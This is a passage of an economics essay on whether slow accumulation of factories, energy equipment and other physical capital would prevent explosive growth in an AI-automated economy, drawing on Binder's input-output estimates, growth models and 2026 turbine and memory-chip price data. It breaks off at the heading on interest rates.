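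The economy of 1947 couldn't make robots or chips, so an automated economy couldn't copy it whole. Binder therefore imagines five islands, each using the methods of a single year (1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017). The 2017 island supplies robots and computers to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, but each has to provide its own construction and business services. An aluminium smelter from 1972, for example, has to use the builders and law firms of 1972, so a single plant can't combine the best parts of different eras. Binder then computes the mix of production across the islands that grows fastest.

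Binder could compare the goods made by 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables with those of earlier years. The comparisons are most reliable when they use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and least reliable when they use sales adjusted for inflation, mostly to compare machinery from 1987 and 2017. The earlier data on heavy industrial goods come mostly from the oldest tables, and the earlier data on machinery come mostly from the 1987 table.

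The table shows growth at emergency plant use, with the short delays that Binder assumes for an automated economy.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With all four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6–7 months |
| Without offices, plus older methods for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7 months |
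| Older methods for all 97 industries, plus every change except using more labour per machine | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The last row leaves out the shift to more labour because the older methods already include it.

The historical figures also have weaknesses. Much of the American capital in 1947 was old because firms had invested little in new buildings during the Depression and the war, so its depreciated value understates the cost of copying it. Older plants also had less pollution-control equipment, so some of the growth they seem to offer would come from allowing dirtier air. Binder also had to estimate the 1947 mix of capital from the 1963 mix.

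### How reliable is the new range?

Binder's central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The lower end is fairly well supported, because growth reaches 1.12 even if we include only his most reliable comparisons and the removal of offices. The upper end looks too high, because even the most favourable combination in the table gives 1.84.

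Delays also matter more when growth is this fast, since long delays make growth rise only with the logarithm of productivity. Removing offices and staff services raises growth by 46% without delays, but by only 29% with Binder's short delays. A fixed delay of just under four months would cause about the same difference. By a rough calculation, doubling that delay would lower growth in the most favourable case from 1.84 to about 1.4.

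These are still rates for an economy that reinvests everything. Under the Ramsey rule, with the same values as before, maximum rates of 1 and 2 per year give actual growth rates of 0.6 and 1.27 per year. Both rates are well above the threshold for explosive growth, and output would double every 7 to 14 months.

The estimates also assume that the redesign work is already done. In a reply to comments, Binder, posting as djbinder, said he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is finished. Human or AI engineers would also have to design and test the short-lived equipment and work out how to run a 1947 steel mill with robots.

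Energy is a bigger gap in the estimate, because Binder did not recalculate the effects of scarcer resources for the redesigned economy. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that, before accounting for delays, an economy without offices could grow at 1.15 per year with today's energy sources but at only 0.48 with today's solar panels. Redesigning everything else would help a solar-powered economy very little, because its panels take 1.57 years to generate the energy used to make them. Unless people are willing to keep burning fossil fuels, doubling in four to eight months requires better energy equipment.

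### A solar panel that repays its energy in a day

Today's solar panels have to survive outdoors for about 25 years, and most of their weight protects them. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore sets out a design that lasts one year. It is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, with two layers of light-absorbing crystals called perovskites. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down.

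A square metre of this film weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules (MJ) to make. In a sunny place it would receive about 200 watts on average, counting nights, and turn about a fifth of that into electricity. That is 40 watts, or 3.5 MJ a day, so in 1.2 days the film would generate as much energy as it took to make.

Better chemistry could not save much of the energy needed to make most materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum for turning ore into metal, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Almost all of the improvement comes from using less material.

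The economy also needs power at night and away from where it is generated, so Binder adds iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. The system then takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, which allows it to double in about a week.

The energy needed to build factories slows growth. Binder's example is an aluminium smelting cell, which takes 2.6 million MJ to build. Making the aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62 million MJ, so the cell has to run for about 16 days before the energy used to make its aluminium equals the energy used to build it. In a slowly growing economy, the energy used to build the cell hardly matters, because the cell runs for years. If the economy doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old, so each tonne of aluminium accounts for a large share of the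 energy used to build the cell.

Adding up 36 processes in this way gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so the maximum is given by

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The growth rate is 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. The equation has the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual delay. Building the factories slows growth as much as an average delay of 15 days would.

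| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| Plus time to process and install the materials | 9 days |
| Plus energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |

Transport between factories would add more time. Across several versions of the design, Binder's doubling times stay between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain takes an extra twelve days.

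Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody has covered fields with film as thin as the design requires. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. The film would exhaust known caesium reserves after two or three doublings of world power use, so engineers would need another recipe. Claude also helped to design the system and estimated the size of the factories, but the result doesn't depend much on those sizes. Aluminium smelters today take 2.4 times as long to match their own energy as Binder's cell does. If the same were true of every plant, the doubling time before delays would rise only from 13 days to 17.

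The larger difficulty is that we can infer little about other limits from a limit on energy. In Binder's tables, even free energy would raise maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. The machine tool industry could replace its own tools in 29 days, but this figure counts only the tools needed to make tools. A tool factory also needs a building, trucks and electricity, and their makers need tools too. When the calculation includes all of these, the economy takes many months to double, even though each industry needs only weeks to make as much of its own product as it uses. Binder has no comparable estimate for vehicles, robots and chips, which could limit growth more tightly than energy.

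### Smaller machines

Making machines smaller could speed up the rest of industry. The commenter on Part 3 who studied a machine shop that copies its own equipment argued that most industrial processes run N times faster if everything is N times smaller. A cutting tool that moves at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. A machine at one-fifth scale and the parts it makes each weigh 1/125 as much, but it makes the parts five times as fast, so it produces its own weight in a fifth of the time. The commenter estimated that smaller machines, round-the-clock operation and shorter-lived equipment would together cut the doubling time from a year to about five weeks. The small machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later.

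The geometry holds for cutting and moving things, but not for some other processes. The commenter mentions ovens, the spread of heat and electric motors. A small furnace also has more surface for its volume, so it wastes a larger share of its heat. Smaller parts are harder to make precisely, since a part one-fifth as long usually needs tolerances one-fifth as large.

Computing may be the worst problem for small robots. A small robot needs about as much computing as a large one, because picking up a small bolt is no easier than picking up a big one. A robot at one-fifth scale handles 1/25 as much material per hour, so it needs 25 times as much computing per tonne of output. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive cut Binder's growth rate by about 40%, so a 25-fold increase in computing could cancel much of the gain from making robots smaller. Simple machines that repeat one motion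 would avoid this problem, but they are also the machines that need the least intelligence.

### What fast-breeding organisms show

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, describes the whole process in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers and copy themselves and their factories about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines build things from the bottom up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots' doubling time to fall as manufacturers gain experience, and they cite fast-breeding organisms to argue that it could eventually reach days or weeks.

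The yearly doubling agrees with Binder's 0.68. The tenfold rise is harder to believe. If the best plants produce only 40–50% more than average ones, better direction alone would fall far short of it. Most of the increase would have to come from new technology, longer operating hours and people moving from other jobs into physical work.

Living things certainly multiply faster than any factory. These are typical times under good conditions:

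| Organism | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria in rich broth | 20 minutes |
| Fastest microscopic algae | About 2 hours |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1.3–4.5 days |
| Fruit flies | 2–4 days |

The figure for fruit flies comes from approximating the growth rate as ln R / T, where R is the number of surviving daughters per female and T is the average gap between generations. A female can lay about 400 eggs, half of them female, and T is about 17 days. If every daughter survives, the population grows at ln 200 / 17, or 0.31 per day, and doubles in 2.2 days. If only one in ten survives, it doubles in 3.9 days.

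Duckweed is the best counterexample to the claim that solar power must grow slowly. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* used it to argue that physics doesn't prevent solar panels from generating the energy used to make them within a day or two. Duckweed lives on sunlight and captures far less of it than a good panel does, yet it can double in under two days. It can do this because it is thin, much like Binder's film. It floats, so it needs no trunk or branches, and nearly all of its cells can collect light.

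But duckweed can't do any work. Fruit flies are much more like robots because they can see, fly and find food, but they eat sugar and protein that other organisms made. A robot factory could also copy itself quickly if somebody delivered the finished motors and chips. Even *E. coli* takes about an hour to double, instead of 20 minutes, when it has to make its own building blocks from sugar and salts.

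The argument still partly holds despite this objection. Duckweed could feed yeast, and yeast could feed flies, and all three populations can double within a few days. So a complete biological supply chain, from sunlight to a moving animal with a brain, can copy itself within about a week.

Living cells multiply using methods that industry doesn't have. They build everything from a small set of molecules, in water, at mild temperatures, and each cell contains the machinery to make more cells. Steel needs a furnace, and a chip needs thousands of steps in a clean room. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or carry energy over long distances. Some writers imagine getting around these limits by breeding swarms of small engineered creatures that merge into larger biological robots and build ordinary factories. Even then,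 the factories would take as long to multiply as any others, unless the creatures could also grow chips and power plants.

Microscopic machines might combine the speed of cells with the strength of metal, but nobody has built a system of them that copies itself from raw materials. Binder argues that if they stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, they would still need batteries and power lines, which would keep doubling times in the range of weeks. He can't rule out doubling times of several days if they did everything locally.

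### How many doublings are left?

Experience might bring faster growth even without such machines. For many products, costs fall by around 20% each time total past production doubles. If the capital needed per unit of output fell in the same way, and the economy's first doubling took a year, the next would take 0.8 years and the one after that 0.64. After eight doublings, which would take just over four years in total, the economy would be doubling every two months.

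This assumption is optimistic. Past cost reductions included large savings in labour, and Binder's historical tables show that capital per unit of output rose at the same time. If labour were free, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to save on capital instead, but they have little experience of doing so.

Room on Earth would also start to run out. Binder's film would supply about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all land, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. That is a 330-fold increase, or a little over eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase around 3,000-fold. That allows between eleven and twelve doublings but would take more than half of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface. With a 20% improvement per doubling, the economy's doubling time would still be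 about four weeks at that point. To double in days, a solar-powered economy would have to improve much faster than most industries have, or move into space.

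## What would a limit on capital do to the explosive growth thesis?

Better methods raise the maximum growth rate, and faster growth can fund the research that finds better methods. The stronger form of the explosive growth thesis, in which growth keeps accelerating, rests on this loop. The weaker form requires only that growth reach 30% a year. Almost any limit on how fast capital can accumulate would rule out runaway acceleration, but only a fairly low one would prevent 30% growth.

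### How growth could run to infinity

In Appendix B of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy in which capital and ideas feed each other. Output is Z × K^d. Z is the level of technology, K is the stock of physical inputs, including AI workers and robots, and d measures the returns to scale. If d is 1, doubling all the inputs doubles output. A fixed share of output becomes new capital:

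dK/dt = sY

Another share pays for research, which improves technology. In steady growth, technology improves r times as fast as research effort grows. Based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate, r is 0.32.

If d is 1 and capital, output and research spending all grow by 10% a year, technology improves by 3.2% a year. Output then has to grow by about 13%, which contradicts the assumed 10%. Because output is growing faster than capital, investment rises relative to the capital stock, and capital grows faster too. No steady growth rate fits the equations, and growth accelerates whenever r + d is greater than 1.

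In the same equations, if doubling research effort doubles the immediate flow of improvements, each doubling of output eventually takes 85% as long as the one before. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would take only about 6.5 times as long as the first. If the first took 1.2 years, as in Binder's main estimate, output would become infinite in about eight years.

It is easy to misjudge when such models reach infinity. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) corrects an error in a proof from a 2019 paper that Jones co-wrote, using a simpler argument that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced. But a correct proof doesn't show that the equations describe real factories. Their weak point is dK/dt = sY, which assumes that output becomes working capital immediately. Once the modeled economy doubles every week, builders would have to finish factories within days of starting them, and later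 within minutes.

### Why a minimum generation time rules this out

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studies the same problem for AI systems that help to design their successors. He treats the process as a series of loops, each of which adds to the system's ability. He calls the length of a loop the generation time, by analogy with populations.

Growth reaches infinity by a certain date only if the lengths of the loops add up to a finite time and the gains from them add up to infinity. Suppose the first loop takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many loops then fit into one year, so adding a single unit each time is enough to reach infinity. If the loops instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit. Only finitely many loops then finish before any given date, so growth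 never reaches infinity, however much each loop adds.

The first condition fails if there is a minimum time that every loop must take. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In AI research, generation times range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography.

The argument is even stronger for factories, because every step from raw materials to a finished machine takes time. The most optimistic solar power design in Binder's series still takes more than a week to double. So physical capital can't grow to infinity in a finite time. Neither can an economy that needs it, unless technology could make a fixed stock of machines infinitely productive.

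What happens instead depends on how much each generation produces. If each one multiplies the total by the same factor, growth settles at a steady exponential rate. Ord considers this quite plausible for AI research. Growth would accelerate while generation times fell, continue at a fast but constant rate once they reached their minimum, and finally level off. If each generation multiplies the total by a larger factor than the last, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. For example, growth could be 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continue in that pattern forever, even though it would look like a runaway process.

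A minimum building time alone therefore doesn't make growth steady. Suppose every factory takes exactly six months to build, while technology improves as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Each generation of machines would produce more successors per machine than the last, and the growth rate would eventually rise by 47% every six months. Before long, a machine would have to produce thousands of copies of itself within months of starting work. No real machine can do this, so the number of successors per machine must also have a limit.

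Together, the two limits set a maximum growth rate. For a generation time of six months, the population formula ln R / T gives a rate of 4.6 per year with ten successors per machine and 9.2 with a hundred. Both rates are far above the threshold for explosive growth, so ruling out infinite growth does little to weaken the thesis as most of its supporters understand it.

### How low would the limit have to be to prevent 30% growth?

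Erdil and Besiroglu's model can be used to calculate how slow capital growth would have to be to prevent explosive growth, though they did not do this themselves. Suppose d is 1 and the stock of machines, buildings, robots and chips can't grow faster than c per year. Output then grows at c plus the rate at which technology improves.

If research effort grows as fast as output, technology improves at 0.32 times the growth rate of output, g:

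g = c + 0.32g, so g = c/0.68

Growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 0.262, so c would have to be at least 0.262 × 0.68, or about 0.18 per year.

This may be too generous when AI systems do the research. If research budgets grow faster than the supply of chips, researchers may only bid up the price of chips. If research effort can grow only as fast as AI hardware, technology improves at 0.32c, and

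g = c + 0.32c = 1.32c

The threshold is then 0.20.

| What happens to research | Growth of output | Capital growth needed for 30% output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grows as fast as output | c/0.68 | 0.18 per year (20% a year) |
| Effort grows as fast as AI hardware | 1.32c | 0.20 per year (22% a year) |
| Technology doesn't improve | c | 0.26 per year (30% a year) |

The calculation measures capital by the number of machines, without adjusting for quality. If a new chip costs the same as an old one and does twice as much, it counts as one chip with better technology. Statisticians try to adjust national accounts for quality, so measured capital in those accounts could grow faster than c.

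It also assumes that all essential inputs keep up with the growth of capital. If scarce land or human labour lowered d to 0.8, the first two thresholds would rise to 0.22 and 0.23.

Technological progress could also take a long time to speed up. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year when capital growth reaches 18% a year, and research effort then grows in line with output. Technological progress would take about 11 years to get halfway to its steady rate of roughly 8% a year. Until it neared that rate, output would grow by less than 30% a year. Automating research could shorten the delay. A sudden tenfold increase in research effort could raise technological progress from 1% to 10% a year if the extra researchers didn't duplicate each other's work.

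These thresholds are low compared with estimates of how fast an automated economy could copy its capital. Binder's main estimate for existing methods is 0.59 per year, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts the maximum with better methods at 1 to 2 per year. If 0.59 were a permanent limit, output could still grow at 0.78 to 0.87 per year, which means it would more than double every year.

The rates of capital growth that explosive growth requires are high compared with the historical record. In its fastest twenty years, East Asia's capital grew about 12% a year, or 0.113 in continuous terms. If no economy could exceed that rate, output would grow by at most 16–18% a year. Explosive growth would require capital to grow 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as that, compared with 2.3 times if we ignore technology.

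If people reinvested all output, a fixed building delay would have to last six years to reduce capital growth to 18% a year. This assumes an output-capital ratio of 0.7, about what Binder's free-labour estimate implies, and depreciation of 6% a year. If people reinvested only half of output, a delay of just over two years would be enough. Some chip and power plants take that long to build, although firms don't spend all the money at the start. But when people reinvest only half, the limit comes partly from their choices, and they could overcome it by saving more or by finding methods that need less capital.

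### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the probability that inputs that might be hard to expand, including capital, land and energy, would prevent explosive growth. They did not give a separate probability for capital.

The argument starts from a 40% chance that a new bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. This number comes from a version of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting events from a short record. If something has happened once over a stretch of length L, the chance that it won't happen again over a further stretch x is 1/(1 + x/L). Erdil and Besiroglu count one bottleneck, population, as growth sped up by 1.5 powers of ten. The chance of getting through one more power of ten without another bottleneck is therefore 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of hitting one.

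Erdil and Besiroglu then lower their probability that scarce inputs will block explosive growth to 10–33%, which their scale labels "unlikely". They note that studies of today's economies find returns to scale well above the 0.68 needed for acceleration, so growth should speed up for at least some time after full automation. Even if the objection is otherwise correct, they argue, a rapid increase in the number of AI workers could produce a burst of explosive growth. They also cite China's growth.

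The first two reasons answer the objection that land is scarce better than the objection that capital accumulates slowly. Returns to scale describe how much more an economy produces once its inputs have doubled, not how long the doubling takes. And AI workers need chips and power plants, so a limit on capital would also limit how quickly their numbers could grow. For capital, the argument relies mainly on China's record and the short model of investment delays. The newer estimates based on input-output tables are much better evidence for the same conclusion.

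Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections. They call five unlikely to block explosive growth and four very unlikely, meaning a probability of 1–10%. If each of the five had a 20% chance of blocking it, each of the four had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that none would block it would be 27%. They instead think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because AI that is good enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others. This seems reasonable for shortages that better engineering can solve, but less so for regulation.

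### What sceptics say

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that in these models, growth eventually fades if returns to capital are even slightly below constant, and output accelerates towards infinity if they are slightly above. Hammond also expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, and points out that US research productivity already halves every 13 years.

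The point about research is a serious objection to endless acceleration, which requires r to stay above zero if d is 1, but it is a weaker objection to growth of 30% a year. If r fell to zero, capital would have to grow at 0.26 per year instead of 0.18 to sustain that growth, and Binder's estimates are well above 0.26.

The knife edge matters less over a few decades than over an infinite period. Suppose technology stops improving and d is 0.9, so output per unit of capital falls by 7% each time capital doubles. If nothing wore out, capital growth starting at 0.59 per year would stay fast enough for explosive growth through about ten doublings. By then the capital stock would be about a thousand times larger, and the economy would probably have run into other limits.

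Hammond also doubts the comparison with China, because China grew from a much lower base. In his analogy, a driver can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. The low base did help China, and the world has nobody more advanced to copy. So although China's record shows that builders can work fast, the world economy might still run out of productive things to build.

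Hammond's essay also raises an objection about demand. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, Hammond expects that production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and investors would be left with something like China's empty cities. This would limit how much people want to invest, not how fast they can build. Hammond struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, but expects AI to speed up growth for a limited time, perhaps dramatically.

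A temporary boom could count as explosive under one definition and not under another. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires growth of 30% in a single year. *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy in the magazine *Asterisk*, uses a stricter test that requires growth to stay at least ten times its average over the past century for at least a decade. Assuming that AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

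Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than any single obstacle, to prevent explosive growth. Materials would be scarce in one industry, data in another and permits in a third. Time is a common bottleneck because crops have to grow, diseases have to progress before doctors can test a cure, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can learn from its explosion. Industries without bottlenecks might advance extremely quickly, but their products would become cheap and make up a smaller share of the economy.

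Besiroglu replied that researchers could save time by running experiments in parallel. They could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once instead of launching one rocket a year and improving the design each time. Better experiments and simulations would also reduce the number of tests needed. Clancy rightly called many of these replies speculative, but the argument for working in parallel is more reliable for construction. Although a hundred crews can't finish one factory a hundred times faster, they can build a hundred factories at once, and the number built at once determines how fast the capital stock grows after the first factories open.

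Besiroglu also proposed a test for whether a scarce resource could severely limit growth. The resource must be vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that great effort could not increase its supply, say, tenfold. This test can miss limits on capital because it ignores how fast supply grows. If the supply of an essential machine rose tenfold over twenty years, the machine would not count as scarce, but its supply would grow by only 12% a year. That would be slow enough to prevent explosive growth if the economy could not use less of the machine.

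Clancy's argument is therefore strongest if one of the many bottlenecks affects a capital good that every industry needs but that input-output tables list only as part of a larger category.

### Could better AI make up for slow capital growth?

The threshold calculation uses an estimate of r from the whole US economy. AI research may have better returns, and its results can spread quickly because a software improvement works on existing chips.

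*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. In the model, growth accelerates without end if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

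A limit on capital would mainly weaken the economic loop, because more money would not buy much more research if the supply of chips could grow only slowly. The technological loop could continue, because better software lets the same chips do more research. If that loop were strong enough by itself, technology could keep accelerating while the number of machines grew at a fixed rate, and the thresholds of 0.18 and 0.20 would be too high.

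The model's results depend on how easily AI can replace human work. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth, and automating 13% is enough to make growth accelerate endlessly. These figures are surprisingly low because, in the model, plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, which the article acknowledges rules out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do.

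A shortage of machines could have a similar effect. Software can improve a power plant's design or efficiency, but can't generate much electricity without the plant. As software improved, the economy would gain less and less from further improvements unless it also had more physical capital. Software could therefore raise growth above the rate in the simple calculation for a while, but probably couldn't make up for very slow capital growth indefinitely.

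### Delaying explosive growth or preventing it

Some obstacles delay explosive growth without making it less likely in the end. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, for example, starting with the wrong mix of industries only delays it by several years. A delay of that length hardly matters for a forecast about the rest of this century, like Erdil and Besiroglu's, but it matters much more to a government planning for the next decade.

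Tasks that only people can do may cause a far longer delay. In Jones and Tonetti's model, such tasks delay explosive growth by about 75 years, according to a webinar summary from Markus' Academy, a Princeton series on economics. The number is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, and they warn that their results may change.

Besiroglu argues that this kind of delay can end in a sudden spurt. While people still do a few slow tasks, productivity builds up in all the others, and automating the last tasks releases it. A limit on capital would not end this way, because an economy that has been slow to build factories has no stock of finished ones ready to use. Technology might have improved in the meantime, but builders would still have to put it into new machines.

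A limit on capital growth below about 0.18 per year would prevent explosive growth for as long as it lasted, unless software did much better than the simple model assumes. How long that would be depends on how quickly people or AI systems can raise the limit. If it started at 0.10 and improved methods raised it by 5% of its value each year, it would reach 0.18 in about 12 years. At 1% a year, it would take nearly 60 years.

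An economy could change enormously without ever reaching 30% growth. If capital grew no faster than it did during East Asia's best twenty years, output could grow by up to 18% a year once technology caught up. At 18%, output would be about 28 times as large after twenty years, while at today's growth rate it would less than double.

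## What evidence would show that the limit binds?

Suppose that AI and robots could do every job and the world's capital still grew by only 10% a year, too slowly for explosive growth. This wouldn't prove that factories take too long to build. People might not want the extra output, lenders might refuse to fund it, or governments might forbid it. Robots might need human help more often than expected. Growth might also be faster than it looks, because official statistics can miss new products. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that electric cars took years to show up accurately in GDP. Counting gigawatts and tonnes would avoid most of the measurement problem, but telling the other explanations apart takes several kinds of evidence.

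### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the return is what finished capital earns in a year, as a share of what it normally costs to build.

| Why capital grows slowly | Return on finished capital | Prices of capital goods | Real interest rates | Build times | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit on building | High for many years | High for many years | Well below the return | As short as anyone can make them | Almost none at equipment makers |
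| Suppliers reluctant to expand | High | High until new plants open | Well below the return | Short, after a long wait for equipment | Almost none at equipment makers |
| Weak demand | Low | Falling | Low | Short | Widespread |
| Expensive finance | High | Falling | Close to the return | Long, because projects run out of money | At equipment makers |
| Regulation | High | Normal or falling | Well below the return | Long before construction starts | At equipment makers |
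| Incomplete automation | Falls as capital accumulates | Rise with builders' wages | Fall with the return | Depend on how many skilled workers are free | Machines without operators |

Equipment makers' order books are especially informative. Customers who can't borrow or get permits don't order turbines, which leaves turbine makers with spare capacity. If turbine makers are running at full capacity and still have a backlog, finance and regulation are probably not the main obstacle. Incomplete automation raises wages, because each worker has more and more machines to look after. Wages would also rise if AI systems were capable enough but people insisted on supervising them.

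If a physical limit binds, capital grows no faster even though finished factories are very profitable, buyers pay far more than usual for equipment, lenders offer plenty of money, and governments grant the permits. This has to last longer than it takes to build new equipment factories, because until then a shortage caused by cautious suppliers looks the same.

High profits alone don't show that the limit binds, because the cost of borrowing can also explain slow growth. A factory that earns 80% of its cost every year but takes five years to build has an internal rate of return of only 24% per year, because investors have to wait so long for income. If they can borrow at 3%, they will still want to build as many factories as possible, so slow growth means that something other than financing is limiting construction. A borrowing rate of 24% would be enough to explain the slow growth.

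### Three tests

One sign that the limit binds would be that the fastest build times stop falling even as spending rises and AI does more of the work. Average build times are less useful because they include delays from permits, queues and inexperienced crews. If robots build the same power plant fifty times and the fiftieth takes as long as the tenth, the build time is probably close to a physical minimum. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at least 6–9 months to build in China, and more often 10–12. Their main example of fast construction is still Tesla's Shanghai plant from 2019, which could mean that build times are near a minimum. But people still do nearly all construction work, so there is little evidence yet of how fast automated construction could be.

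Another test is whether extra spending buys more capital or only raises its price. If spending on a capital good doubles and its price rises by 50%, buyers get a third more of it, and higher prices account for 58% of the increase in spending, measured in logs. If the limit binds, that share should stay close to 100% even after suppliers have had several years to expand.

A third test is to compare countries. If regulation is the obstacle, places with lighter rules should build faster, and at the moment they do. Fabs take half as long to build in Taiwan as in the United States, and according to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes two years or more to build in most Western countries. American companies can convert an existing car plant in 6–10 months, so their crews aren't always slow. Much of the delay in the West is therefore not physical.

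If capital growth levelled off at the same rate in countries with very different laws, a physical limit would be a much better explanation than a legal one, unless those countries all depended on one supplier, as chip fabs depend on ASML. A purely legal limit would also be hard to maintain everywhere. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of England, which tried to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

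China's builders are among the fastest in the world, but its capital stock grew by only 7.2% in 2023. Something other than construction speed must have limited that growth.

### Prices and profits in late 2026

Gas turbines are in very short supply. The American manufacturer GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). In the third quarter it shipped 5 gigawatts of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 11. It had 122 gigawatts under contract, nearly twice the 62 gigawatts of a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). At 5 gigawatts a quarter, these would take about six years to deliver, and the company has already sold delivery slots for 2032. Its power division's profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation rose by 8 percentage points to 21.4%.

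These figures fit both a physical limit and reluctant suppliers, but turbine makers' spending points to reluctance. If they had reached a physical limit, they would be spending heavily on new factories and getting little for it. Instead, the three largest together invest only about $5 billion a year. GE Vernova alone expects $16–17 billion of free cash flow in 2026, and part of it will help pay for a $9 billion takeover of Trench Group, a purchase that adds no factories to the economy.

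Memory chip prices have risen even faster. Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The report forecasts a further 20% rise in the fourth quarter, which would triple the price in nine months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower forecast of 10–15%, which would still nearly triple the price.

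Reports conflict on whether the supply of memory is growing. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. But the research firm TrendForce says shipments are still growing as manufacturers add capacity, according to *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经. Both can't be true of the whole market, so the cuts may affect only some customers. If manufacturers are holding back chips they could sell, they are partly choosing to cause the shortage.

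Much of the extra money that cloud companies are spending goes on higher memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it goes from 47% to 68%. If so, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. The forecast dates from August, when memory prices were rising faster than they are now, so the real shift may be smaller. Even so, it shows that spending can be a poor guide to the growth of physical capital.

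TrendForce expects memory prices to rise more slowly in 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then rise by 8–31% over the year. The slowdown may reflect weaker demand rather than supply catching up, because phone and computer makers are struggling to pay today's prices.

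For transformers, the lengthening wait for delivery suggests a shortage too, but a queue doesn't reveal whether manufacturers can't expand or won't.

Tobin's q, the market value of a company relative to the cost of replacing its capital, should also be high if a limit binds. At the end of October, GE Vernova was worth $234 billion, nearly 47 times what the three largest turbine makers together invest in a year. That suggests a high q, but investors are also paying for the company's patents, service contracts and other divisions. Its shares were about 27% below their peak of the past year even though its order book had kept growing. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that share prices can be high because investors expect large profits, accept low returns, or hope to resell for more. A high q is therefore good evidence of a limit only if it lasts for years.

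### What interest rates show

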